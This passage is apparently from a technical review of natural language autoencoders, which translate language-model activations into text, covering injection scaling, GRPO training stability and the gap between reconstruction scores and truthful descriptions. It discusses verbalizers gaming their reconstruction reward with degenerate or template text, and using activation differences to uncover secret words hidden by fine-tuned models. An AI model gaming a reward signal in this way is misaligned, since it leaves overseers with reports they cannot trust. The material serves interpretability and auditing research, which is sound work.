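Nobody has published a careful comparison of the two methods. Bauer and colleagues report that every run with NLA-style injection on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than addition, but they did not run a formal ablation, and the methods differ in layer, operation and strength. They suspect the difference in layer explains the result. Vectors at the start of the model point in quite different directions from later ones, but from the second layer onwards the directions change little between layers. An activation added after the second layer is therefore added to vectors more similar to it.

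They also changed the oracle's formula by doubling the strength:

x → x + 2‖x‖ · h / ‖h‖

If h and x are at right angles, this raises the activation's share of the squared length from a half to four-fifths. The overall benefit was marginal, but the score on their hallucination test, where higher is better, rose from 79% to 85%. Their explanation is that language models tend to give tokens roughly equal weight, and a single token rarely holds everything an answer depends on. A longer vector may help overcome that tendency.

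An NLA can also use addition. *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b*, a verbalizer trained only with the supervised warm start, uses the original oracle formula on activations from layer 24. It comes from the same online account as Bauer and colleagues' models, so it isn't independent support for their view. Its documentation warns users to run it with the formula it was trained on. Someone who used embedding replacement instead would probably get fluent text with no sign of the mistake.

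### Choosing the scale

Replacement requires a value for α. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose it with a small experiment during the warm start. For each candidate scale, they train one verbalizer on the correct summaries and another on summaries shuffled among the activations. Both can learn the style and common vocabulary of the summaries, but only the first can benefit from reading the vector. The difference in final loss is therefore a rough measure of how much information gets through:

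gap(α) = L_random(α) − L_correct(α)

They pick the α with the largest gap. Their printed formula reverses the two losses, but their description requires the order used here. The measure is imperfect because a longer vector can change the loss a lot even before training. But it takes little compute, and the best value was reasonably stable across models.

These sweeps led to a rule of thumb, which is to set α to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer:

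α ≈ Quantile₀.₇₅ { ‖h‖ }

As an invented example, suppose that token embeddings have length 1 and five sampled activations have lengths 60, 80, 90, 100 and 400. The 75th percentile is 100, so α = 100. Using the mean would give α = 146, because the one very long vector raises the mean.

Suppose the verbalizer's first ten layers together add an update of length 20 at right angles to the injected vector. If the researcher scales the activation to length 1, the length of an ordinary embedding, the sum has a cosine similarity of 1 / √(1² + 20²) ≈ 0.05 with the activation's original direction, so it points almost entirely along the update. With α = 100, the similarity is 100 / √(100² + 20²) ≈ 0.98.

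Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer much the same explanation for why a large α helps, though they call it a hypothesis and have not studied the mechanism carefully. They suggest that the vector passes through the early layers relatively unchanged until it reaches layers that can read it. This is plausible because models such as Qwen and Llama rescale the vector before each attention and MLP step, so making it longer doesn't make the updates correspondingly larger.

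They also found the verbalizer meaningfully sensitive to α, but they did not adjust α again during reinforcement learning. The best scale for imitating summaries may not be the best for reconstruction.

### What normalising removes

Both injection formulas divide the activation by its own length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that scaling activations to length one for the reconstruction loss also makes training more stable.

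Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations much longer than the rest, and without normalisation a few of these can dominate the loss. If 999 activations had length 100 and one had length 10,000 (again, invented numbers), and each were reconstructed with a squared error of 30% of its squared length, the 999 ordinary vectors would contribute about 3 million to the total error and the outlier would contribute 30 million. Training would then concentrate on one vector in a thousand, and the size of its steps would depend on whether a batch happened to contain an outlier. After normalising, every vector counts equally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier tried to limit the outliers' effect by taking a logarithm of the reward, but normalising made the logarithm unnecessary for that purpose.

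The cost is that the verbalizer receives exactly the same input for h and for 3h. An NLA can't report that an activation is unusually long, and the reconstructor gets no credit for recovering the length. For two vectors of length one, the squared error depends only on the angle between them:

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

Putting a reconstruction back into the target model therefore requires rescaling it to the original activation's length, as in the patching experiments on rhymes. If an activation's length encoded information, such as the model's confidence in a conclusion, the description could capture it only if the direction changed too.

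### Learned maps and readers from other models

Instead of a fixed scale, a researcher can train an affine map, a matrix A and an offset b, to convert the activation into a suitable input:

x → A h + b

Multiplying the vector by a matrix can turn it towards directions that the early layers handle well, which changing α cannot do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this informally, found a small improvement and weakly recommend it for future systems.

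It can also connect models of different sizes. *SAEVerbalizer* trains affine maps from layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B and layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B to layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, so that the largest model can explain features of the smaller ones. These models split text into the same tokens, which makes it easy to pair their activations position by position. The features are directions, not complete activations, and for them the method uses the matrix without the offset. This follows from the algebra, since adding a direction v to an activation changes the mapped result by

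[A(h + v) + b] − [Ah + b] = Av

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a more elaborate adapter, which lets a model from another family read the vector. The adapter first expands the activation into eight vectors, called context slots, of the size the reading model expects:

C = LN(reshape(W h + b))

LN is layer normalisation, which puts each vector on a standard scale. The adapter also has 64 learned query vectors, Q, which are the same for every activation. Each query collects information from the slots by attention, then goes through a small feed-forward network (FFN):

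Q̃ = Q + Attention(LN(Q), LN(C))

Q_new = Q̃ + FFN(LN(Q̃))

After two rounds, the 64 resulting vectors go in front of the question as if they were 64 word embeddings. Several slots are needed because attention weights must add up to one. With only one slot, every query would put all its weight there and receive the same information.

This adapter has 241 million parameters and reached a validation loss of 1.639, lower than the 1.674 of the best plain feed-forward adapter, which has 860 million parameters. With it, Qwen3-4B could read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its answers scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, against 0.379 when Llama read its own activations. Moving to a new target model doesn't require retraining the reader. When the researchers froze a Qwen reader trained on Qwen activations and trained only a new adapter for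 Llama, the score was 0.346.

With so many trained parameters, the reader might answer well while making little use of the activation. To check this, the researchers removed the adapter's output and kept the fine-tuned reader. It still did fairly well on classification-style questions, where knowing the usual form of the answers helps, but was much weaker on facts and summaries. The activation thus matters most for content specific to the text.

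A model seems to have only a modest advantage in reading its own activations, and further training can remove it. Zhao and colleagues, who use the same adapter, found that after supervised training, Llama scored 0.458 on its own activations and Qwen3-4B scored 0.389. After four rounds of preference training, the models scored 0.608 and 0.624, respectively.

### Fine-tuned versions of the target

Investigators often want to read a model that was fine-tuned after the verbalizer was trained. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, but used them to recover secret words from fine-tuned ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between fine-tunes of the same model, though they did not study it carefully.

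Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this transfer on four of Anthropic's released NLAs. One of them is *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, whose documentation gives an FVE of 0.752 on its training data. For each of the four target models they used 20 fine-tuned versions, each hiding a different secret word. They compared the change in FVE with how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

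shift = mean squared distance between fine-tuned and original activations / variance of the original model's activations

A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as the activations for neutral prompts typically are from one another. The table gives the median shift and the mean change in FVE for neutral prompts and for prompts that ask for the secret word.

| Target model | Shift, neutral | FVE change, neutral | Shift, secret-word prompts | FVE change, secret-word prompts |
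|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

Scores dropped substantially only for Llama, whose NLA had started from a higher score, so even its worst results were comparable to those for the original Qwen. But Qwen2.5-Coder had been retrained more heavily, with continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, and it differed so much from the original that the NLA was no longer usable.

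The study divides every error by the original model's variance, so FVE rises if fine-tuning makes activations more alike and easier to reconstruct. The gains for Qwen therefore don't necessarily mean that the NLA describes the fine-tuned models better.

A stable FVE also doesn't show that the descriptions mention what fine-tuning changed. Suppose an NLA described each activation as though it came from the original model. If the shift from fine-tuning were unrelated to the existing reconstruction error, FVE would fall only by the size of that shift, about 0.1 for neutral prompts on Qwen and Gemma.

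### Differences between two activations

A more direct way to find out what fine-tuning changed is to run both models on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

The subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common, including the content of the prompt. It also cancels the large component that ordinary activations share, so the verbalizer receives a kind of vector that an NLA has never trained on.

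Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested whether NLAs respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations at all. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and had the NLA describe

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

The verbalizer described each of 30,176 combinations four times. When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer, so association with that word doesn't explain the result.

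This is good evidence that the NLA responds to the sign of each term, but it is an easier test than a true difference. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of their common component, whereas in Δ that component cancels.

To test the differences themselves, the researchers compared each secret-word model with its original on 20 neutral prompts and sampled four descriptions at every token position. The descriptions named the secret word for most models. Success rates were highest before the user's message, in the system prompt and the formatting tokens around it, and were mostly below 30% within the message.

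At positions before the user's message, the activation can't depend on what the user writes, so all 20 prompts give the same vector. An investigator can therefore look for a hidden change without designing a prompt or letting the fine-tuned model write anything. But a high success rate at such a position comes from repeated descriptions of one vector, and the success rates there were close to either 0% or 100%.

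Some words also appeared in the descriptions regardless of which secret the model was hiding. On Qwen, for 40% of the differences from models with other secrets, at least one of the four descriptions contained "book". Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing a description with those of other fine-tunes before interpreting it.

Normalising Δ adds a further risk. It scales every difference to the usual length, so trivial and drastic changes reach the verbalizer at equal strength. The verbalizer could then describe a difference that is mostly noise in the same confident terms as a real one. Reporting the size of the shift next to the description would at least make such cases visible.

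The second test used three Qwen models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An AI agent read each method's output and guessed what the fine-tuning had done, and its answer was graded from 1 to 5. The NLA averaged 2.67, an activation oracle 3.18 and the Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes with other techniques, 3.55. An agent that could only question the original and fine-tuned models averaged 1.80. The oracle read a layer halfway up and the NLA read layer 20 of 28, so the gap between them may partly reflect the choice of layer. The NLA's score also suffered because its descriptions usually opened with a genre label, such as a blog article, which the agent took for the main finding, and mentioned the financial advice only in passing.

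Further training on differences helped one of the two models tried. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with a bonus b for naming the right word:

reward = −2(1 − cos(Δ, Δ̂)) + b · [the description names the word]

Here Δ̂ is the reconstructed difference. Training used six of the secret-word models, mixed with analogies. On seven other secret-word models, training with b = 1 raised the share of descriptions naming the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen NLA mostly named the wrong secret words less than 2% of the time, although it began to mention "snow" for several models that were hiding a different word. With b = 0.5, it learned to describe a game of concealment for nearly every input, even when the vector contained no sign of one.

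## Keeping reconstruction training stable

If an NLA describes a game of concealment for nearly every input, the problem is in its training, and changing the source layer or injection scale won't fix it. The NLA that did this was trained with a bonus for naming secret words, but training on reconstruction alone can also fail. One difficulty is that the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn from each other's output, so when one changes, the other's training target changes too.

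### One training step

In each step of joint training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample a group of descriptions for every activation in a batch, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. They then use the reconstruction errors to update both models in parallel, the reconstructor with one step of gradient descent and the verbalizer with one step of reinforcement learning. No gradient passes from the reconstructor into the verbalizer, and they treat the reconstructor as fixed within the step when computing the reward.

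For the open models, the reinforcement learning algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each description only with others of the same activation. This matters because some activations are much harder to reconstruct than others, and a poor description of an easy one could otherwise earn more than a good description of a hard one. If the descriptions in a group have rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of description i is

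A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The developer ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, documents a public run with a simple version of the update. Leaving out details such as how it averages over tokens, it minimises

−(1/n) Σ A_i log P(z_i | h) + β · KL

P(z_i | h) is the probability that the verbalizer assigns to description z_i given h. A positive advantage raises that probability and a negative one lowers it. The second term is the KL penalty, with weight β.

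Suppose four descriptions have rewards of −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.25. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.0354, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. The update makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

Now suppose the rewards are −0.2505, −0.2500, −0.2495 and −0.2500. The differences are a hundred times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are again −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. In the first group, the best description probably contained information that the worst one left out. In the second, the difference might come from a comma, but training pushes the verbalizer just as strongly towards the higher-scoring description. GRPO therefore amplifies noise whenever all the descriptions of an activation get nearly the same reward. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but this helps only when the standard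 deviation is about as small as the constant.

The other option is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as in the training code described for a different task on the documentation page *reinforcement learning*. The largest advantage would then be 0.05 in the first group and 0.0005 in the second, so the updates would shrink as the descriptions converged. But activations with widely spread rewards would dominate each batch. The public NLA runs don't include a comparison of the two versions.

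### Nonsense from an untrained start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found training unstable without a warm start, and the arithmetic above suggests why. If an untrained verbalizer's descriptions are all unrelated to the activation, the reconstructor can do little better than return the average vector. All the rewards in a group are then nearly equal, so the normalised advantages mostly reflect chance differences between descriptions.

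The warm start supplies descriptions that already differ in how well they fit, and it usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers admit that their prompt for Opus 4.5's summaries is leading. They ask what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends, and they require the last item to describe the final token. They mostly used ordinary documents rather than chats, because a document has no assistant character whose thoughts Opus might try to guess.

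The quality of the warm start can matter more than the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, AlexWortega first used 3,000 documents with summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5. The reconstructor scored 0.363 on those summaries but only 0.053 on the verbalizer's own text. A run with 300 steps of GRPO on the same amount of data reached 0.122. A new warm start, with 9,000 documents and about $22 worth of summaries from DeepSeek V3, scored 0.353 without reinforcement learning. It changed both the summarizing model and the amount of data, so it isn't clear which helped.

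### Degenerate text with a rising score

A run can produce worse and worse text while its FVE improves, as happened in some of the early Anthropic experiments that had no warm start. The reconstructor trains on whatever the verbalizer writes, readable or not. Suppose a meaningless string turns up slightly more often for legal texts than for others. The reconstructor learns to map it to a vector typical of legal texts, which raises the reward for using the string there, so the verbalizer writes it more often. As both models improve at their task in this way, the descriptions become useless to a human reader.

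A warm start makes this less likely because the reconstructor already understands English summaries, so English earns a good reward from the first step. The KL penalty then makes it costly to move away from that English. It measures how much more probable the current verbalizer makes its own text than the warm-started verbalizer would:

KL = E [ log P_now(z | h) − log P_start(z | h) ]

If a word's probability has risen from 0.25 in the warm-started verbalizer to 0.5 in the current one, the word adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the penalty. A garbage token whose probability has risen from one in a million to 0.5 adds about 13. The penalty therefore discourages garbage much more strongly than it discourages new choices between ordinary words.

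Similar penalties are common when training language models on human preferences. In that setting, a frozen copy of the initial model supplies the comparison, as the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first such work on language models continually adjusted the penalty weight β to keep drift near a chosen target, whereas current practice uses a small constant or no penalty. The documented NLA runs also use a constant, most often 0.01. A constant β penalizes drift but sets no maximum, so the verbalizer can keep moving away from its starting style as long as the gain in reward outweighs the added penalty.

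Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen garbled text in runs with both safeguards. They still think enough optimisation would probably produce text that only the reconstructor can interpret.

Neither safeguard prevented a milder collapse in AlexWortega's runs on Qwen3-1.7B, which used a warm start and a logarithmic reconstruction reward. The verbalizer settled into a fixed template, with openings such as "Incomplete phrase", yet the FVE rose from 0.353 to 0.40. Some part of the text must still have varied with the activation, perhaps a word quoted inside the template, because identical text would make the reconstructor return the same vector every time, and no constant vector scores above 0. AlexWortega's explanation, that the reconstructor memorised the template, is therefore incomplete.

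To fix this, AlexWortega replaced half of the reward with a contrastive one, which is high only when the reconstruction matches its own activation better than the others in the batch. The FVE was then 0.382, or 0.362 in a version that sampled descriptions in parallel and took 33 minutes instead of five hours. AlexWortega classes both runs as free of collapse. But in the faster run, all twenty published sample descriptions open with "Syntactic feature: The last token". They then quote the token and describe what kind of phrase should follow, often with grammatical explanations that are wrong, such as labelling "approximately" a comparative adjective. Quoting the last token is enough to tell most activations in a batch apart, so the contrastive reward can be high even if the descriptions omit the subject of the text.

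AlexWortega also proposes a test for collapse, which compares the reconstructor's score on the warm-start summaries with its score on the verbalizer's text:

gap = FVE(summaries) − FVE(verbalizer's text)

The gap was 0.05–0.11 in runs classed as healthy and about 0 in collapsed ones. The test could also flag a successful run as collapsed, because the gap also closes when the verbalizer conveys more than the summaries do. This happened in *TinyNLA*, a small project that trained an NLA for GPT-2 on a laptop. Its reconstructor scored −0.099 on summaries of the text and +0.005 on the verbalizer's descriptions. The score fell to −0.321 when the reconstructor received the description of a different text, so the descriptions contained information about their own texts. Testing mismatched pairs like this and counting how many descriptions share an opening is a safer check than measuring the gap.

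### A frozen reconstructor

If the reconstructor is updated during training, it and the verbalizer can drift into nonsense together. Freezing it after the warm start prevents this joint drift, but the verbalizer can still learn to write nonsense that scores well. The reconstructor was trained on summaries, so its output is unpredictable for text unlike them, and some odd phrases will happen to produce vectors close to the right answer. A verbalizer that samples thousands of descriptions per step will find such phrases, and training will never correct the frozen reconstructor's response to them.

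In the self-published reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B, the verbalizer reportedly learned to exploit a frozen reconstructor, but the reward collapsed to noise when the reconstructor adapted continuously. As a compromise, the author retrained the reconstructor every ten GRPO steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues update theirs at every step and report no such collapse. The reproduction sampled only four descriptions per activation, which may have made its rewards noisier to begin with.

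Learning rates also differ between runs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the verbalizer and the reconstructor the same rate. Another public run, ceselder's *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, gives the reconstructor five times the verbalizer's rate, which lets it follow changes in the descriptions more closely. Both runs worked, so the schedule may not need to be exact, but the reconstructor seems to need some updates.

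### Noisy updates

The accidental differences that GRPO amplifies should partly cancel when the update averages over many activations. If a comma happens to help one description and hurt another, its effects on the update oppose each other. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of activations, so going from 96 to 504 per step reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. A larger group also helps, because its mean and standard deviation depend less on any one unusual description.

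These are the batch sizes of ceselder's two runs, each with eight descriptions per activation. ceselder chose the larger batch (reported as both 504 and 522) for the Qwen3.6-27B run to reduce noise and because training "converged higher". *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a batch size between these two, with 256 activations and eight descriptions of each.

Averaging can't remove a consistent quirk of the reconstructor. If the reconstructor produces slightly better vectors whenever a description repeats a phrase, every group pushes the verbalizer toward repetition, and a larger batch only makes that push more reliable.

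Reinforcement learning can also leave a verbalizer more sensitive to rounding errors. The model card *nla qwen3 4b universal av grpo* describes a verbalizer for Qwen3-4B that reads layers 4 to 31. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced the share of reconstructions pointing away from the true activation (a negative cosine) from 6.4% to 0.6%. But the card calls the resulting weights "numerically touchy" and advises against running them in a 16-bit number format on Apple GPUs. Anyone who does might mistake a numerical error for failed training.

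### The logarithm in the reward

Besides the KL penalty, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made one other change to the plain reconstruction reward, which was to take a logarithm:

r = −log ‖h − ĥ‖²

Scaling the activations to length one had already removed the logarithm's original purpose. In informal experiments, leaving the logarithm out slowed training and slightly lowered scores on tests about the target model's chain of thought. At the same FVE, though, the descriptions scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence. The researchers suggest that omitting the logarithm may be better.

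It isn't clear why the logarithm should affect the writing. In the first group of four descriptions above, it would change the advantages only from −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0 to about −1.3, −0.1, 1.5 and −0.1. It may change the balance between reconstruction and the KL penalty. The logarithm multiplies a small difference in error by about 1/error, which is 4 at an error of 0.25 and 10 at 0.10. If the training code subtracts the KL penalty from this reward before calculating advantages, the penalty has less influence as reconstruction improves. That would make training faster and the prose worse, as the researchers saw. This explanation doesn't work if the code adds the penalty after calculating advantages, as in the formula for ceselder's run.

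The test of the logarithm was at least an ablation, in which the researchers removed it and looked at what changed. AlexWortega's comparison of rewards comes close to one, but it covers only seven runs on a single small model. The evidence for the other remedies is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start after some early runs failed, but they published no matched runs with and without it, and they report no run without the KL penalty. Only practitioners' experience supports continued reconstructor updates and large batches as cures for instability. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports repeatable results on Qwen3-8B across three seeds per variant, but every variant used the same stability settings, so the results don't show which parts of the recipe are necessary.

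### Results and costs of public runs

The table compares five runs. The scores are FVE, but the last two runs calculate it differently from the first three.

| Target model | Before reinforcement learning | After | Length of reinforcement learning | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.5 days | 16 H100 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 | 800 steps, about 4 days | 6 B200 | ceselder |
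| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.33 | 0.51–0.55 | 500 steps | 6 B200 | ceselder |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed reward | 0.353 | 0.382 | about 5 hours | V100 | AlexWortega |
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.005 | 3,000 steps | 4 GB laptop GPU | *TinyNLA* |

The first two runs used similar amounts of processor time. Sixteen H100s for 36 hours is 576 processor-hours, and 800 steps of 440 seconds on six B200s, a newer and faster chip, is 587. Neither figure includes the warm start. The Gemma-3-27B verbalizer that Anthropic's researchers released, *nla gemma3 27b L41 av*, has an FVE of 0.763 on its training data, which is higher than the table shows.

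The Gemma-4 run levelled off much lower. It trained on far fewer descriptions, 768 per step against about 4,000 for Qwen3.6, and roughly an eighth as many over the whole run. Its score is also uncertain. ceselder tested it on only 20 fixed prompts, with an error of about five points either way, and the fresh batches used in training scored about 0.44 by the end. The verbalizer could exceed 0.581, the reconstructor's score on the warm-start summaries, which ceselder treats as a ceiling. This is possible because the verbalizer receives the activation, while the summaries were written from the text alone. *TinyNLA*'s verbalizer overtook the text summaries between steps 250 and 500.

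The choice of baseline can shift a score by ten points. For activations of length one, the usual baseline error is 1 − ‖h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Some code rescales the average to length one, which makes it a worse prediction and raises the baseline error to 2(1 − ‖h̄‖). In ceselder's Gemma-4 run the usual baseline is 0.627, so the rescaled one would be about 0.78, and an FVE of 0.55 would become 0.64. AlexWortega divides by 0.78. If that is the rescaled baseline, the 0.382 in the table corresponds to about 0.23 on the usual scale. AlexWortega also describes the 9,000-document warm start as nearly matching Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, citing 0.375 for that NLA, but the NLA's documentation gives 0.752.

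*TinyNLA*'s score, by contrast, looks worse than it is. Its reconstructions have a fixed length, but it divides the error by the usual baseline, so the best constant guess scores −0.184. Its FVE of +0.005 is therefore 16% of the way from that guess to a perfect reconstruction. The score was −0.045 after the first 1,500 steps and was still rising after 3,000.

The same project later moved to Qwen2.5-0.5B and closed 43% of the distance, but most of the improvement came from a shortcut. The verbalizer learned to end almost every description by quoting the current word. A summary of the text plus one sentence naming that word closed 36–38% without using the activation. Some descriptions also contained stray fragments in other languages. The project plans to give the reconstructor the current word directly, so that repeating it no longer improves the verbalizer's score. Anthropic's warm-start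 prompt also includes an instruction to describe the final token, so part of larger NLAs' scores may come from the same shortcut.

### When to stop training

Most of the gain in reconstruction comes early. In ceselder's Qwen3.6-27B run, the FVE rose from 53.0% to 65.7% in the first ten steps, which took a little over an hour. It reached 72.6% at step 100, after half a day, and 77.5% at step 590, after three days. This fits the logarithmic pattern that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. The FVE rose 6.9 points from step 10 to step 100, and if every tenfold increase in steps added as much, it would be 77.9% at step 590.

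Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily over training, which didn't surprise them, since nothing in the reward favours good writing. Descriptions may also grow longer. ceselder subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every token beyond 192. The FVE was 75.5% at both step 280 and step 320, but the reward fell from −0.110 to −0.124, probably because some descriptions had begun to exceed the limit.

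The worse prose might be acceptable if the content kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested three Claude NLAs on five tasks with known answers. Scores generally rose with FVE, though sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. This NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout, yet scored highest on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

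In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the same Qwen3-8B runs that became worse at revealing solution methods and the age of books kept improving at revealing secret words and artificially added concepts for most of the 500 steps. No single stopping point therefore suits all of these uses. ceselder published verbalizers from every hundredth step of the Qwen3.6 run and guesses that the one from step 300 is the most useful.

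Longer reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce a better starting point for other training either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four stages to answer questions, as an activation oracle does. All four beat an oracle trained directly from Opus 4.6, but the version with only the warm start sometimes beat those with reinforcement learning.

The audit of the altered Haiku 3.5 shows that a finding can depend heavily on which stage of the NLA's training is used. The researchers applied the NLA to nine prompts and counted terms related to reward-model bias. Mentions generally became more common as training went on, but they spiked about halfway through and then fell back. The researchers can't explain the spike, but they suggest that it may be noise from counting matching words, or that an NLA's ability to report a single concept may not improve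 steadily.

Someone who had saved only one verbalizer from that run could have judged the concept's prominence quite differently. Saving several takes few resources compared with the training, but reproducing each one's original score requires the reconstructor from the same step. ceselder kept only the final reconstructor, so nobody can recalculate the exact scores of the earlier Qwen3.6 verbalizers.

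## Why a good reconstruction score does not show that the text is true

Even an exact score would show only how well the reconstructor can rebuild activations from the descriptions. It is tempting to conclude more, because the reconstructor never receives the vector and still recovers most of it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The reconstructor learns about the activation only from the description.
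2. It rebuilds most of the activation.
3. The description therefore carries information about the activation.
4. What the description says is therefore true of the activation.

The first step holds by design, because the reconstructor's input text consists of only the description and a fixed prompt. The Claude NLAs' measured FVEs of 0.6–0.8 support the second. The third follows from the first two, since a description unrelated to the activation couldn't help to rebuild it.

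The fourth step doesn't follow. Two models can pass information through any convention that both have learned, and the convention need not agree with English. Let V(h) be the description that a verbalizer writes for an activation h, and R(z) the vector that its reconstructor builds from a description z. Let S be the operation of exchanging the words "cat" and "dog" throughout a text. Now define a new pair:

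V′(h) = S(V(h))

R′(z) = R(S(z))

Exchanging the words twice restores the original text, so

R′(V′(h)) = R(S(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The new pair produces exactly the same reconstructions, and so has the same FVE, even though it describes every text about cats as a text about dogs. The reconstruction loss alone therefore can't distinguish it from the truthful pair.

A description can also be accurate and help the reconstructor without showing what the model is doing with the text. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the source text verbatim. An NLA can't copy every passage in full, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and some training passages are longer.

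In practice, the warm start and the KL penalty make a swapped vocabulary unlikely. But neither tests whether the text is true, so if the warm start trained the verbalizer to write falsehoods, the penalty would help preserve them.

### Training on deliberately false descriptions

In 2026, researchers tested that case by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. The runs differed only in the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. A control run with ordinary summaries reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the released NLA's score, which they attribute to the smaller dataset.

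They began with a mild corruption, adding one sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Qwen surely holds no such opinion, so if the sentence survived training, that would show that Claude's summaries could make a model appear to have views it lacks. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with it. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run, removed the sentence completely.

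A sentence that appears in every description can't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. It also uses up part of this verbalizer's 150-token limit, so training favours replacing it with words that vary with the input.

The researchers then tried to make the corruption harder to remove by telling Claude to work a love of Carthage into each point. One summary compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". These references also disappeared quickly, because they took up space better used for plainer wording. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. By the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 contained the word, and neither expressed admiration (one referred to Carthage College).

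In both experiments, training removed words because they didn't help reconstruction, not because they were false, so a false claim that did help should survive. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore told Claude to identify each text's important features and then write nonsense related to them, making every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude didn't follow the instruction perfectly, and it almost always quoted the text's last word correctly.

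To measure truthfulness, the researchers ran both finished NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with instructions to give partial credit generously and skip claims it couldn't judge. The researchers call a claim that is true of the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows for certain what Qwen was computing.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
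|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction between the two NLAs. The remaining difference in FVE was 0.02, which is smaller than the differences that batch size or the choice of baseline can cause. But the NLA with the false start still made plausible claims only about a tenth as often as the other.

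Reinforcement learning improved the ordinary NLA's reconstructions but cut its share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as their Claude NLAs trained, so the decline may be specific to small models or small datasets. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either case.

The percentages depend on how strictly the judge graded. For a text about strength training that broke off in the middle of the word "exercise", both NLAs wrote about exercise and correctly quoted the fragment "exer". But the NLA with the false start said the text described a book, and both invented the sentence that ended in the fragment. A more generous judge could have given both some credit for the topic and the fragment. The comparison between the NLAs is more reliable than the percentages because the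 same judge scored both.

The researchers note that they tested one small and fairly old model. Their ordinary NLA also made far fewer accurate claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, despite having a higher FVE. A larger verbalizer might recover better from a false start. But the argument above needs only one counterexample, and these two NLAs had nearly the same score and very different accuracy.

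### How false text can carry information

The researchers offer two explanations for how an NLA can reconstruct activations so well from mostly false claims. The first is that most of the accuracy comes from a few true details. Claude quoted the last word correctly even when told to lie, and that word is very useful for reconstruction. Earlier work found that deleting the final paragraph of an NLA's description, which concerns the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs barely affects it.

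To test this explanation, they trained another NLA on only the final paragraphs of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the control's 0.70 after 780. The NLA could therefore achieve almost the whole score without the paragraphs about the text's topic and style, which are the parts most likely to interest a reader. The small GPT-2 and Qwen projects described earlier found a similar shortcut, in which the verbalizer repeated the current word.

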